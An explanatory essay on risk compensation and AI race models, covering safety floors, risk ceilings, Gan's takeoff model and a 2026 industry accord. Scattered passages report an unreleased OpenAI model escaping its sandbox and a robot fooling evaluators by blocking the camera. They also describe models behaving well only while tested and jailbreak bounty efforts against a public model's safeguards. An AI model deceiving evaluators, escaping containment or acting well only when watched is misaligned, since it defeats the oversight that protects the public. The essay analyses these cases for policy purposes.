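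A risk limit restricts the choice of C. Suppose the law allows release only if the chance of survival is at least 0.9. Then

e^(−C/S) ≥ 0.9, so C ≤ −ln(0.9) · S ≈ 0.105 · S

With S = 2, the developer may build only up to C = 0.21, instead of the 1 it would have chosen. With S = 4, it may build up to 0.42 instead of 3. The developer still responds to better safety by building more, and doubling the safety work doubles the capability it releases, but survival stays at 0.9, so more safety work no longer leads it to exceed the risk limit.

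The limit doesn't necessarily encourage safety work. At S = 2, a little more safety work is worth about 0.30 per unit to the unregulated developer but only about 0.09 to the regulated one, because the regulated developer's weaker system leaves less danger to remove. A government that wants more safety research as well as less risk may have to pay for the research or require it separately, which is safe to do with the limit in place.

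In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, finds a similar contrast in a model of a whole period of AI development. The paper compares a ceiling on the monthly chance of losing control of AI with rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power. Under those rules, capabilities arrive on fixed dates, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. The ceiling fixes the risk instead, so the length of the delay varies.

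The delay can be long. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the lab spends all its computing power on it. Under the policies Gan favours, the lab first does only safety research, then develops at the usual pace. Its computing power grows in the meantime, so it has more to spare for continuing safety research during development. These policies can keep risk under the ceiling with at most a year's delay if safety research is productive enough. If the lab puts all its spare computing power into safety, the total risk is 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which the plan works, and customers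 lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

These figures are based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The ceiling is also harder to enforce than a minimum share of computing power for safety. Officials need to see how a lab uses its chips to enforce the minimum, but Gan notes that enforcing the ceiling requires third parties to assess the danger itself.

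### If the test overstates safety

Nobody can yet assess the danger very precisely. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

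If the test overstates safety work by a factor of two, a system with S = 2 is scored as S = 4. The developer may then release it at C = 0.42, where the true chance of survival is 0.81 instead of 0.9. In general, if the test overstates S by a factor of m and the developer builds up to the limit, the chance of survival is 0.9 to the power m. This is higher than the 0.607 without any rule as long as m is below about 4.7. With a tenfold error, the chance of survival is 0.35.

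The tenfold case requires the developer to believe the test. A developer that knows the truth won't want to go beyond C = 1 even if the test allows it, so at worst a bad limit has no effect. A misleading test is far more dangerous without a limit. If a developer at S = 2 believes its system is twice as safe as it is, it will build C = 3, and survival falls to 0.223. With the 0.9 limit, survival is 0.81 for the same twofold error.

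*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists several ways such errors can arise. In one example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A more capable system might behave well on purpose during training and testing. A test may also be accurate but narrow, so that developers relax because a model refuses to help with weapons made from viruses, even though it still gives advice on weapons made from other germs. The suggested remedies include outside auditors and releasing models in a way that lets the developer withdraw or restrict them later.

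Some safety researchers argue that if company leaders hold back a system only because of the dangers they can see, solving those dangers brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the ones they can't see. On this view, making a hidden danger visible is worth nearly as much as solving it. A required test could reveal hidden dangers if it looks for new ones, or bring the release forward if it only checks for known ones.

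### Are developers holding back at all?

When Trammell published the model, a critic replied that AI companies weren't showing "meaningful restraint" and perhaps never would. If a developer is already building the most capable system it can, safety work can't lead it to build a more capable one, so the work only reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed with the critic about 2024, but he expected this to change once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks.

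By 2026 there were clear cases of restraint. OpenAI slowed its training of new models in August after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards.

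Better safeguards have also led to a wider release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a limited group of organisations that defend software. It hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts how it did so less than three months later. Separate AI systems monitor the public model, Claude Fable 5, for dangerous requests, which go to a weaker model instead. According to Anthropic, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI's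 *Path to Astra* sets out the stronger safeguards that the rating required for release.

Here S rose and C rose because of it, which is the first half of risk compensation. Anthropic's safeguards make each use of the model much less dangerous, but far more people use it, and nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on total risk. A pause of a few weeks also doesn't show how far below its preferred capability a company is staying. The cases refute the objection that developers never hold back, but they don't establish the large restraint that a backfire requires.

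Trammell points out that safety work lowers risk until developers react to it, which usually takes time. He adds that this delay also makes compensation hard to detect, because a researcher who publishes a safety technique won't see capabilities jump the next month. But the period of lower risk can be short, since the whole sequence took less than three months for Fable 5.

The third objection is that much of what people call safety work, especially testing, measures how dangerous a system is without making it safer. Trammell accepts this, and recommends such tests where a developer underestimates the risk. This reverses the earlier example. If S is really 2, a developer that believes it is 4 builds C = 3 and has a 0.223 chance of survival. An accurate test brings it back to C = 1 and raises that chance to 0.607. But an accurate test can also lower the chance of survival by reassuring a developer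 that overestimates the risk. A developer that believes S is 1 builds nothing dangerous, and learning that S is 2 lowers its chance of survival from 1 to 0.607. Without a risk limit, then, the effect of an accurate test depends on whether the developer had underestimated or overestimated the risk.

### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, everyone else might also accept the developer's trade, since the benefits grow along with the danger. Guest and colleagues describe a case, which they call the dangerous valley, where externalities lead the developer to make a choice that is clearly against society's interest.

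An invented example shows where the valley lies. A developer gains 10 if its finished system works safely and loses 10 if the system causes a catastrophe. Society as a whole also gains 10 from a safe release, but loses 190 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is r, the developer wants to release when 10(1 − r) > 10r, which means r is below 50 percent. Society gains from the release only when 10(1 − r) > 190r, which means r is below 5 percent.

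At a risk of 60 percent, the developer doesn't release the system, so society faces no risk from it. If safety work cuts the risk to 30 percent, the developer releases the system, and the risk to society rises from zero to 30 percent. Further safety work that cut the risk to 2 percent would make the release worthwhile for everybody. The valley is the range between 5 and 50 percent, where the developer is willing to release a system that is still too dangerous for the rest of the world.

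The valley can arise from a single decision about whether to release, with no change in the system's capability. The two thresholds differ only because the developer ignores some of the harm. Guest and colleagues mainly propose a licence, which lets a regulator block releases that carry more risk than society will accept. In the example, a licence with a limit of 5 percent removes the valley. They also suggest having developers share very large profits, to make release less tempting. That would be a weak substitute here, because the developer would have to give up about 95 percent of its gain to bring its own threshold down to 5 percent.

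They add that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. The escape at OpenAI in 2026 involved an unreleased model. A test that the law requires only before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

### When safety effort follows visible accidents

In September 2026, after the OpenAI incident, another argument appeared for how safety improvements can undo themselves. It concerns the amount of safety effort rather than the choice of capability, and it includes governments and the public as well as the developer. Alarming incidents make people more aware of the risk, so companies and governments do more about safety. Incidents then become less frequent, people worry less, and the effort declines. Safety effort responds to the number of visible warning signs as air conditioning on a thermostat responds to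 temperature.

Suppose a company adds safety staff whenever it has more than two alarming incidents a year, and moves some to other work whenever it has fewer. It then receives a free tool that halves the number of incidents, so it cuts safety staff until incidents return to two a year. If those staff were also guarding against a danger that produces no early incidents, such as a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, that danger is now greater.

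OpenAI's conduct fits the upward half of this cycle, in which safety effort rises after an incident. Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs in which its more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs being monitored. Evidence that effort falls after a quiet period would take longer to appear. The argument's proponents expect the adjustment to be slow and uneven, and governments may well overshoot.

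The argument leads some of its supporters to say that, while AI is too weak to take over, companies should perhaps delay some protective measures so that the warning signs stay visible. That gives up real protection now for a political reaction that may not come. Mandatory testing is a safer source of warnings. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its Critical threshold. The evidence about Astra came from assessing the model's abilities, so nobody had to suffer an attack to get it. But if a developer can quietly fix whatever a required test finds and publish only the pass, the public sees fewer warning signs than it would have without the law. Requiring developers to publish failures as well would keep those signs visible.

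## Several developers: how competing to be first lowers care, and what a common minimum does

Externalities lead even a developer without rivals to take too little care. Rivals give it another reason to do so, since staff and computing power used for care can't also be used to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calls this a familiar mechanism, and many models of it build on the one Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. Their model is simple enough that a safety floor can be added by hand.

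### A race decided by capability minus safety

Each developer in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the risk of disaster. That level is the probability that the winner's AI works without a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent risk.

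A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival's AI succeeds. E, or enmity, measures how much a developer minds losing. At E = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out developers who would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Take two developers who know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − D. It would then win with a safety of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − E)s. Staying behind is at least as good as long as

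(1 − E)s ≥ s − D, so s ≤ D/E

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the laggard to overtake it. This level is the lead divided by the enmity, D/E, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. As the lead shrinks to zero, the leader's safety level also falls to zero.

The best case is 0.4. There is also an equilibrium in which the laggard drops its safety to 0 and the leader can't go above 0.2 without losing, which leaves an 80 percent risk.

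### Adding a floor

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a mandate, but we can use their model to work out its effect. Suppose a law requires both developers to have a safety level of at least 0.3. The law seems useless, because the leader has already chosen 0.4 and the laggard would lose anyway.

In fact the leader's safety rises to 0.5. To overtake a leader at 0.5, the laggard would have to go below 0.3, which the law forbids, so the leader can afford the extra care. It can't go further. At 0.6, the laggard could legally drop to just under 0.4 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.4, when staying behind would bring it only 0.3. With a common floor f, the leader's safety is therefore

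the larger of D/E and f + D, up to a maximum of 1

The floor cuts the risk from 60 to 50 percent and removes the worse equilibria, since the laggard can no longer go down to 0. It also makes both developers better off by their own standards. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.25, because a disaster would have hurt the laggard too.

In the example, a floor has this effect only if it is above 0.2, which is how low the laggard would have to go to threaten a leader at 0.4. A regulator who looked only at the leader's safety might reject a floor of 0.3 as too weak to matter. The floor helps more when the rivals are more hostile. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2 without a law, but a floor of 0.3 still raises it to 0.5.

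All this assumes that the required tests measure all of a developer's care. Suppose instead that safety is the sum of tested and untested care, and that lawmakers aim for a total of 0.3 by requiring 0.15 of tested care and expecting another 0.15 of untested care. The laggard can pass the test with 0.15 of tested care and drop the untested care. Since 0.15 is below 0.2, its threat to the leader is as strong as before, and the leader stays at 0.4. The laggard drops its untested care to win, and would do so even if it had plenty of staff, so this isn't displacement. To raise the leader to 0.5, the law would have to require 0.3 of tested care alone, and all of that care would have to actually improve safety.

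### More rivals and more information

For races with more than two developers, Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, the developers have similar capabilities, so one can win by being slightly less safe. When µ is large, the most capable developer usually wins.

They compare three situations. In the first, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. They think this is close to the real position of AI researchers who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If all n developers choose the same safety s, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a developer's chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth E·s to it. But the developer loses x of safety in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(E·n), so safety falls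 as the number of developers grows.

In the other two situations, developers know either only their own capability or everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What developers know | Two developers, µ = 1 | Five developers, µ = 1 | Two developers, µ = 5 | Five developers, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
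| Only their own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More developers usually mean more risk. The exception is in the middle row, where going from two developers to five reduces the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent if µ is 5. Developers who know only their own capability cut safety when that capability is low, and with five in the race the winner is less likely to have low capability.

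More information also tends to increase risk, and the risk is never higher when developers know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, than when they know more. Whether it is safer for them to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the parameter values. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer at µ = 1 and more dangerous at µ = 5. In the paper's results for maximum enmity, knowing only their own is safer.

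Rivals can learn how capable a system is from its published test results. If the model is right, a safety-testing law that makes developers publish their results could therefore intensify the race.

A later forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, casts doubt on that conclusion. It traces the result to the model's assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, which always justifies the small added risk. When developers are uncertain about capabilities, the same cut only slightly changes their chance of winning, which is why ignorance looks so safe in the model. In a real race, nobody can be sure that slightly less testing will decide the winner, and the runner-up may still do well commercially.

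Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which a higher score improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The size of the improvement depends on how "decisive" the race is. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and take more care, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. They find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does. They suggest that the American atomic bomb project put speed ahead of safety partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got.

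*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also supports openness, but for a different reason. The two firms it models can keep holding back as long as each can see that the other is doing the same. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. On balance, publishing test results seems more likely to help than to hurt, unless two developers are so close that a small edge would decide who wins.

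### Does the floor still work when luck matters?

The forum post gives a rule for when a developer should cut safety. The proportional fall in the chance that its own system is safe, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, must be smaller than the share of value it would lose if its rival won instead. For example, if a cut makes the system 10 percent less likely to be safe and the developer 20 percent more likely to win, the ratio is one half, so the cut is worthwhile only if the developer would lose more than half of the value if its rival won.

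That share depends on the rival's care as well as its aims, because losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a careless one. So a common minimum that makes one developer more careful should give the other less reason to cut corners, even without a cliff.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest can be used to check this. A developer whose score is g higher than its rival's wins with probability

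1 / (1 + exp(−m·g))

where m is the decisiveness. At m = 10, a developer that is 0.1 ahead wins 73 percent of the time. For two equally capable developers, a little more safety helps in the half of races that each wins, and lowers its chance of winning at the rate m/4, at a cost of E·s for each race lost. Setting 1/2 equal to (m/4)·E·s gives

s = 2/(m·E), up to a maximum of 1

With m = 10 and E = 0.5, both developers choose a safety of 0.4. In the winner-takes-all version, two equally capable developers would choose 0.

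If one developer again has a lead of 0.2, the numerical solution for the equilibrium has the leader choosing a safety level of 0.53 and the laggard 0.41. The total risk, counting only the winner's system, is 51 percent. A common floor of 0.3 changes nothing, because both are above it. A floor of 0.5 directly affects only the laggard, but the leader's safety also rises, from 0.53 to 0.61, and the total risk falls to 42 percent. The indirect benefit of a floor therefore doesn't depend on the cliff, but the floor has to be higher than the level the laggard would choose without it.

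Both versions still treat the race as a single event with one prize. A reader of the forum post thought that most of the pressure comes instead from the money and power that each slightly stronger system brings over hundreds of rounds.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

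In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of success is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As an illustration, suppose a safe AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is r, the expected payoff from building AGI is 20(1 − r) − 100r, which is negative when r exceeds one in six. At a risk of 30 percent, building AGI first has an expected payoff of −16, but if a rival with the same risk gets there first, the firm's expected payoff is −30. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but if someone is going to,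 each would rather build it itself.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why AI companies sometimes ask for rules that would bind them. He says in the UChicago Harris account that such requests needn't be public-spirited, because shared constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The floor in the earlier example would also appeal to both developers, since it raised both their payoffs.

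Without a law, a developer might try to slow the race by promising to go slowly itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can work if the promise is credible, because rivals respond by slowing down too. In the contest with luck, two equally capable developers start with a safety of 0.4 each, a total risk of 60 percent and expected payoffs of 0.30 each. If one commits to a safety of 0.6, the other's best reply is to raise its own to about 0.56. Total risk falls to 43 percent, and payoffs rise to 0.40 for the developer that made the promise and 0.46 for its rival. But once the rival has slowed down, the first developer would do better still by lowering its safety to 0.52. A rival that expects this has less reason to slow down. A mandate solves this problem by attaching a real penalty to breaking the promise.

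Limiting resources, for example by restricting computing power in the hope of slowing everyone down, is less reliable. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can work on safety as well as speed. In that case, a restriction would delay AGI but raise the risk per system. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The paper also supports a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

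Jensen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how computing power turns into safety. In their model, performance is

p = B·Xₚ^β

where Xₚ is the computing power that a developer spends on performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is the computing power it spends on safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how much computing power helps with each job, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it gets more capable. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More expensive computing power therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

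For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a shortage halves everything a developer spends, starting from odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent risk. If θ is 1.5, the weaker system is so much easier to control that the risk falls to 8.5 percent. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work matters more, and the risk rises to 11.7 percent. Nobody has a good measurement of θ for frontier AI, so it is hard to predict whether a limit on computing power would lower or raise the risk.

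### When the rule misses a racer

A law binds only the developers in its jurisdiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is much harder beyond a single state's borders. Jensen and colleagues add that countries may deliberately regulate too little to outcompete each other.

How much this matters depends on which developer escapes. The table again uses the race in which the highest score always wins, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

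| Who must meet the floor | Floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.3 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Laggard only | 0.3 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader only | 0.3 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.5 | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Leader only | 0.5 | Laggard | just under 0.3 | just over 70% |

A floor of 0.3 on the laggard alone works as well as a common floor, because it removes the threat that kept the leader from taking more care. The same floor on the leader alone has no effect. A floor of 0.5 on the leader alone backfires, because the laggard overtakes with a less safe system. The last row of the table corresponds to the best-known worry about regulation, that a country will handicap its own careful developers and let careless ones abroad win the race.

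That row depends heavily on the cliff, however. In the contest with luck, at m = 10, a safety floor of 0.6 on the leader alone reduces total risk from 51 to 45 percent. The leader loses more often, but its system is safer, and the laggard, under less pressure, raises its safety from 0.41 to 0.46. A floor on the leader alone backfires only when the race is extremely decisive. At m = 200, where a developer that is 0.02 ahead wins 98 percent of the time, a floor of 0.5 on the leader alone raises total risk from 63 to 68 percent.

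In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) looks at a race in which the losers' systems are dangerous too. Several developers work on the same technology, and if any of them goes past its hidden danger point, everybody suffers the catastrophe. Looser restrictions make a developer's system stronger but bring it closer to the danger point, so the total risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

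In any equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, they all adopt the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. The developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk, so being stricter than that developer lowers one's chance of winning without making the world safer. Any stricter developer therefore loosens its restrictions until they match. The developer that most wants to win, relative to its fear of catastrophe, determines how loose everyone's restrictions are.

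Polborn's numerical example gives the size of this effect. Let π be the value of winning to the keenest developer, as a fraction of its loss from a catastrophe, N the number of developers, and α the advantage that looser restrictions bring. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Jensen and colleagues' model.) If risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the safest equilibrium has a risk of

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) · (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

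With two developers and α = 3, a developer that is twice as loose as its rival wins eight times out of nine if there is no catastrophe. If both value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is 6.7 percent. If one of them instead values winning at half the loss, the more cautious developer becomes looser too, and the risk rises to 23.1 percent.

Suppose a law now caps each developer's risk at 5 percent. If it binds both, the total risk is 5 percent. Working through Polborn's payoffs for a law that misses one of them gives two quite different answers:

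| Whom the cap binds | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23% |
| The cautious developer only | 10% |
| The reckless developer only | 6% |
| Both | 5% |

A rule that misses the reckless developer leaves twice as much risk as a common rule would. It still removes more than half of the original risk, because the reckless developer no longer needs such a dangerous system to beat its rival. The cautious developer also benefits, although it alone obeys the rule and usually loses the race. Its expected payoff rises from −0.19 to −0.09 because the lower risk of catastrophe is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning. The gain could be smaller with other numbers, but the example shows that a rule can be worthwhile even if it misses one developer.

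Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two rivals. At α = 30, with winning worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is 41.7 percent with two developers, 32.0 percent with five and 21.1 percent with ten. With more rivals, each developer is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions a little, but would suffer just as much from a catastrophe. His later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds more danger with more firms, but it models a different situation, in which more firms divide up a fixed pool of resources. In the earlier paper, care uses no resources, and all the systems share a single danger point, so ten developers at the same level are no more dangerous than two. If their systems could fail independently, each extra developer would add to the total risk.

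When states compete, a rule that slows only one of them also changes the gap between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how that gap affects risk. Two states gradually learn how to use a new technology safely, and each can wait or deploy it early at greater risk. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on deploying early, and the leader may then take more risks too. In the second case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete while taking less risk.

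So a mandate that slows only the leading state could be harmless, harmful or even helpful. It does the most damage if a laggard that had given up comes to think it might win by taking more risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap between leader and laggard directly, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

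*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country should drop its own safety rules to win before a hostile rival does. It argues that a country which builds AGI first without strong safeguards will lose control of it at once, as the technology spreads around the world. The race models give another reason to doubt this view, because dropping a common floor lets the rival cut its care too. The leader in the earlier example would go back from 0.5 to 0.4 with the same lead as before. The case for dropping the rules is stronger if they never bound the rival, but even then it depends on a race in which a small delay is very likely to change the winner.

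A leader may also be able to win the cooperation of a rival that the common minimum doesn't cover. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself because each side does better by keeping to it. Jensen and colleagues note in their summary of the result that it doesn't work for rivals that are too close in capability. A common minimum would help those rivals most, since without one a leader that is barely ahead can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead.

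## The White House Accord of September 2026: safety audits without a limit on speed

Rival developers can also agree on safety measures without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the government test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

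Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company committed to. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The second is an internal team that makes sure these controls work. The third is an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company. For the fourth, each board has an independent committee to oversee what the other layers find. The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings at which they set standards for safety.

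The accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. But at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

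Because the accord is voluntary, it provides evidence about what audits can do, but not about the effects of requiring them. But a law that copied its four layers would also let each developer go as fast as it liked. Gan's model gives an idea of how much that freedom matters.

### How the model works

The model covers developers' progress through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI during that time.

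Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. If K is the developer's total computing power and x the share it spends on capability research, capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. K doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each level of capability. Halving x from 50 to 25 percent therefore delays arrival by only 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1.

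Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. At the usual 5 percent share it grows by 0.086 a month. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times the learning. The danger per month, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model of capability F, which accumulates every month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which accumulates with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

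Delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also adds months of living with dangerous models. Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. For developers at full speed it is 0.083, so if all three arrived a month later, H would fall from about 1.39 to 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

### Why no developer waits

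A catastrophe destroys every developer's business. If there isn't one, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Suppose one of three racing developers considers waiting another month. Its own system accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so the delay would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent by improving the chance of survival. But it would lose 0.25 percent because its profits would arrive later, and 2.5 percent because a rival would be more likely to win the prize. The gain and the losses cancel, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three waited together, nobody's odds of winning would change, so each would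 lose only the 0.25 percent and gain the full 8.3 percent, about 33 times as much.

The table gives the results with the safety share held at 5 percent.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
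| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on speed, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule on speed, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan tuned the prize contest so that three racing developers would choose 50 percent, so that row is an input, and the other rows follow from it. The 69-month rule nearly halts research at first. But computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than everything the developer had at the start. The rule also sets the pace that would suit the developers best if they could all be held to it. That pace doesn't account for harm to anyone else, which would presumably justify going even slower.

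Adding developers speeds up the race because each one has more rivals who could win the prize and is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among all the developers, so the rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from their racing harder. If each system instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five.

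### What a safety minimum does to the race

The accord's audits can lower risk only by improving safety work, so Gan bounds their effect by forcing every developer to spend more on safety.

| Required safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk with a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

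A 25 percent mandate, far more than anyone promised in the accord, lowers the risk by over 21 percentage points. It also makes the developers race faster, because a month of delay removes less danger when they know more about safety. If they had kept research at 50 percent, Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 46 percent. Risk compensation through the faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit, far from enough to make the mandate backfire.

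The size of this response depends on the fact that the payoff in the model includes no customer revenue during the period. With 25 percent of computing power going to safety, the developers put all of the remaining 75 percent into research and stop serving customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they would probably speed up by less.

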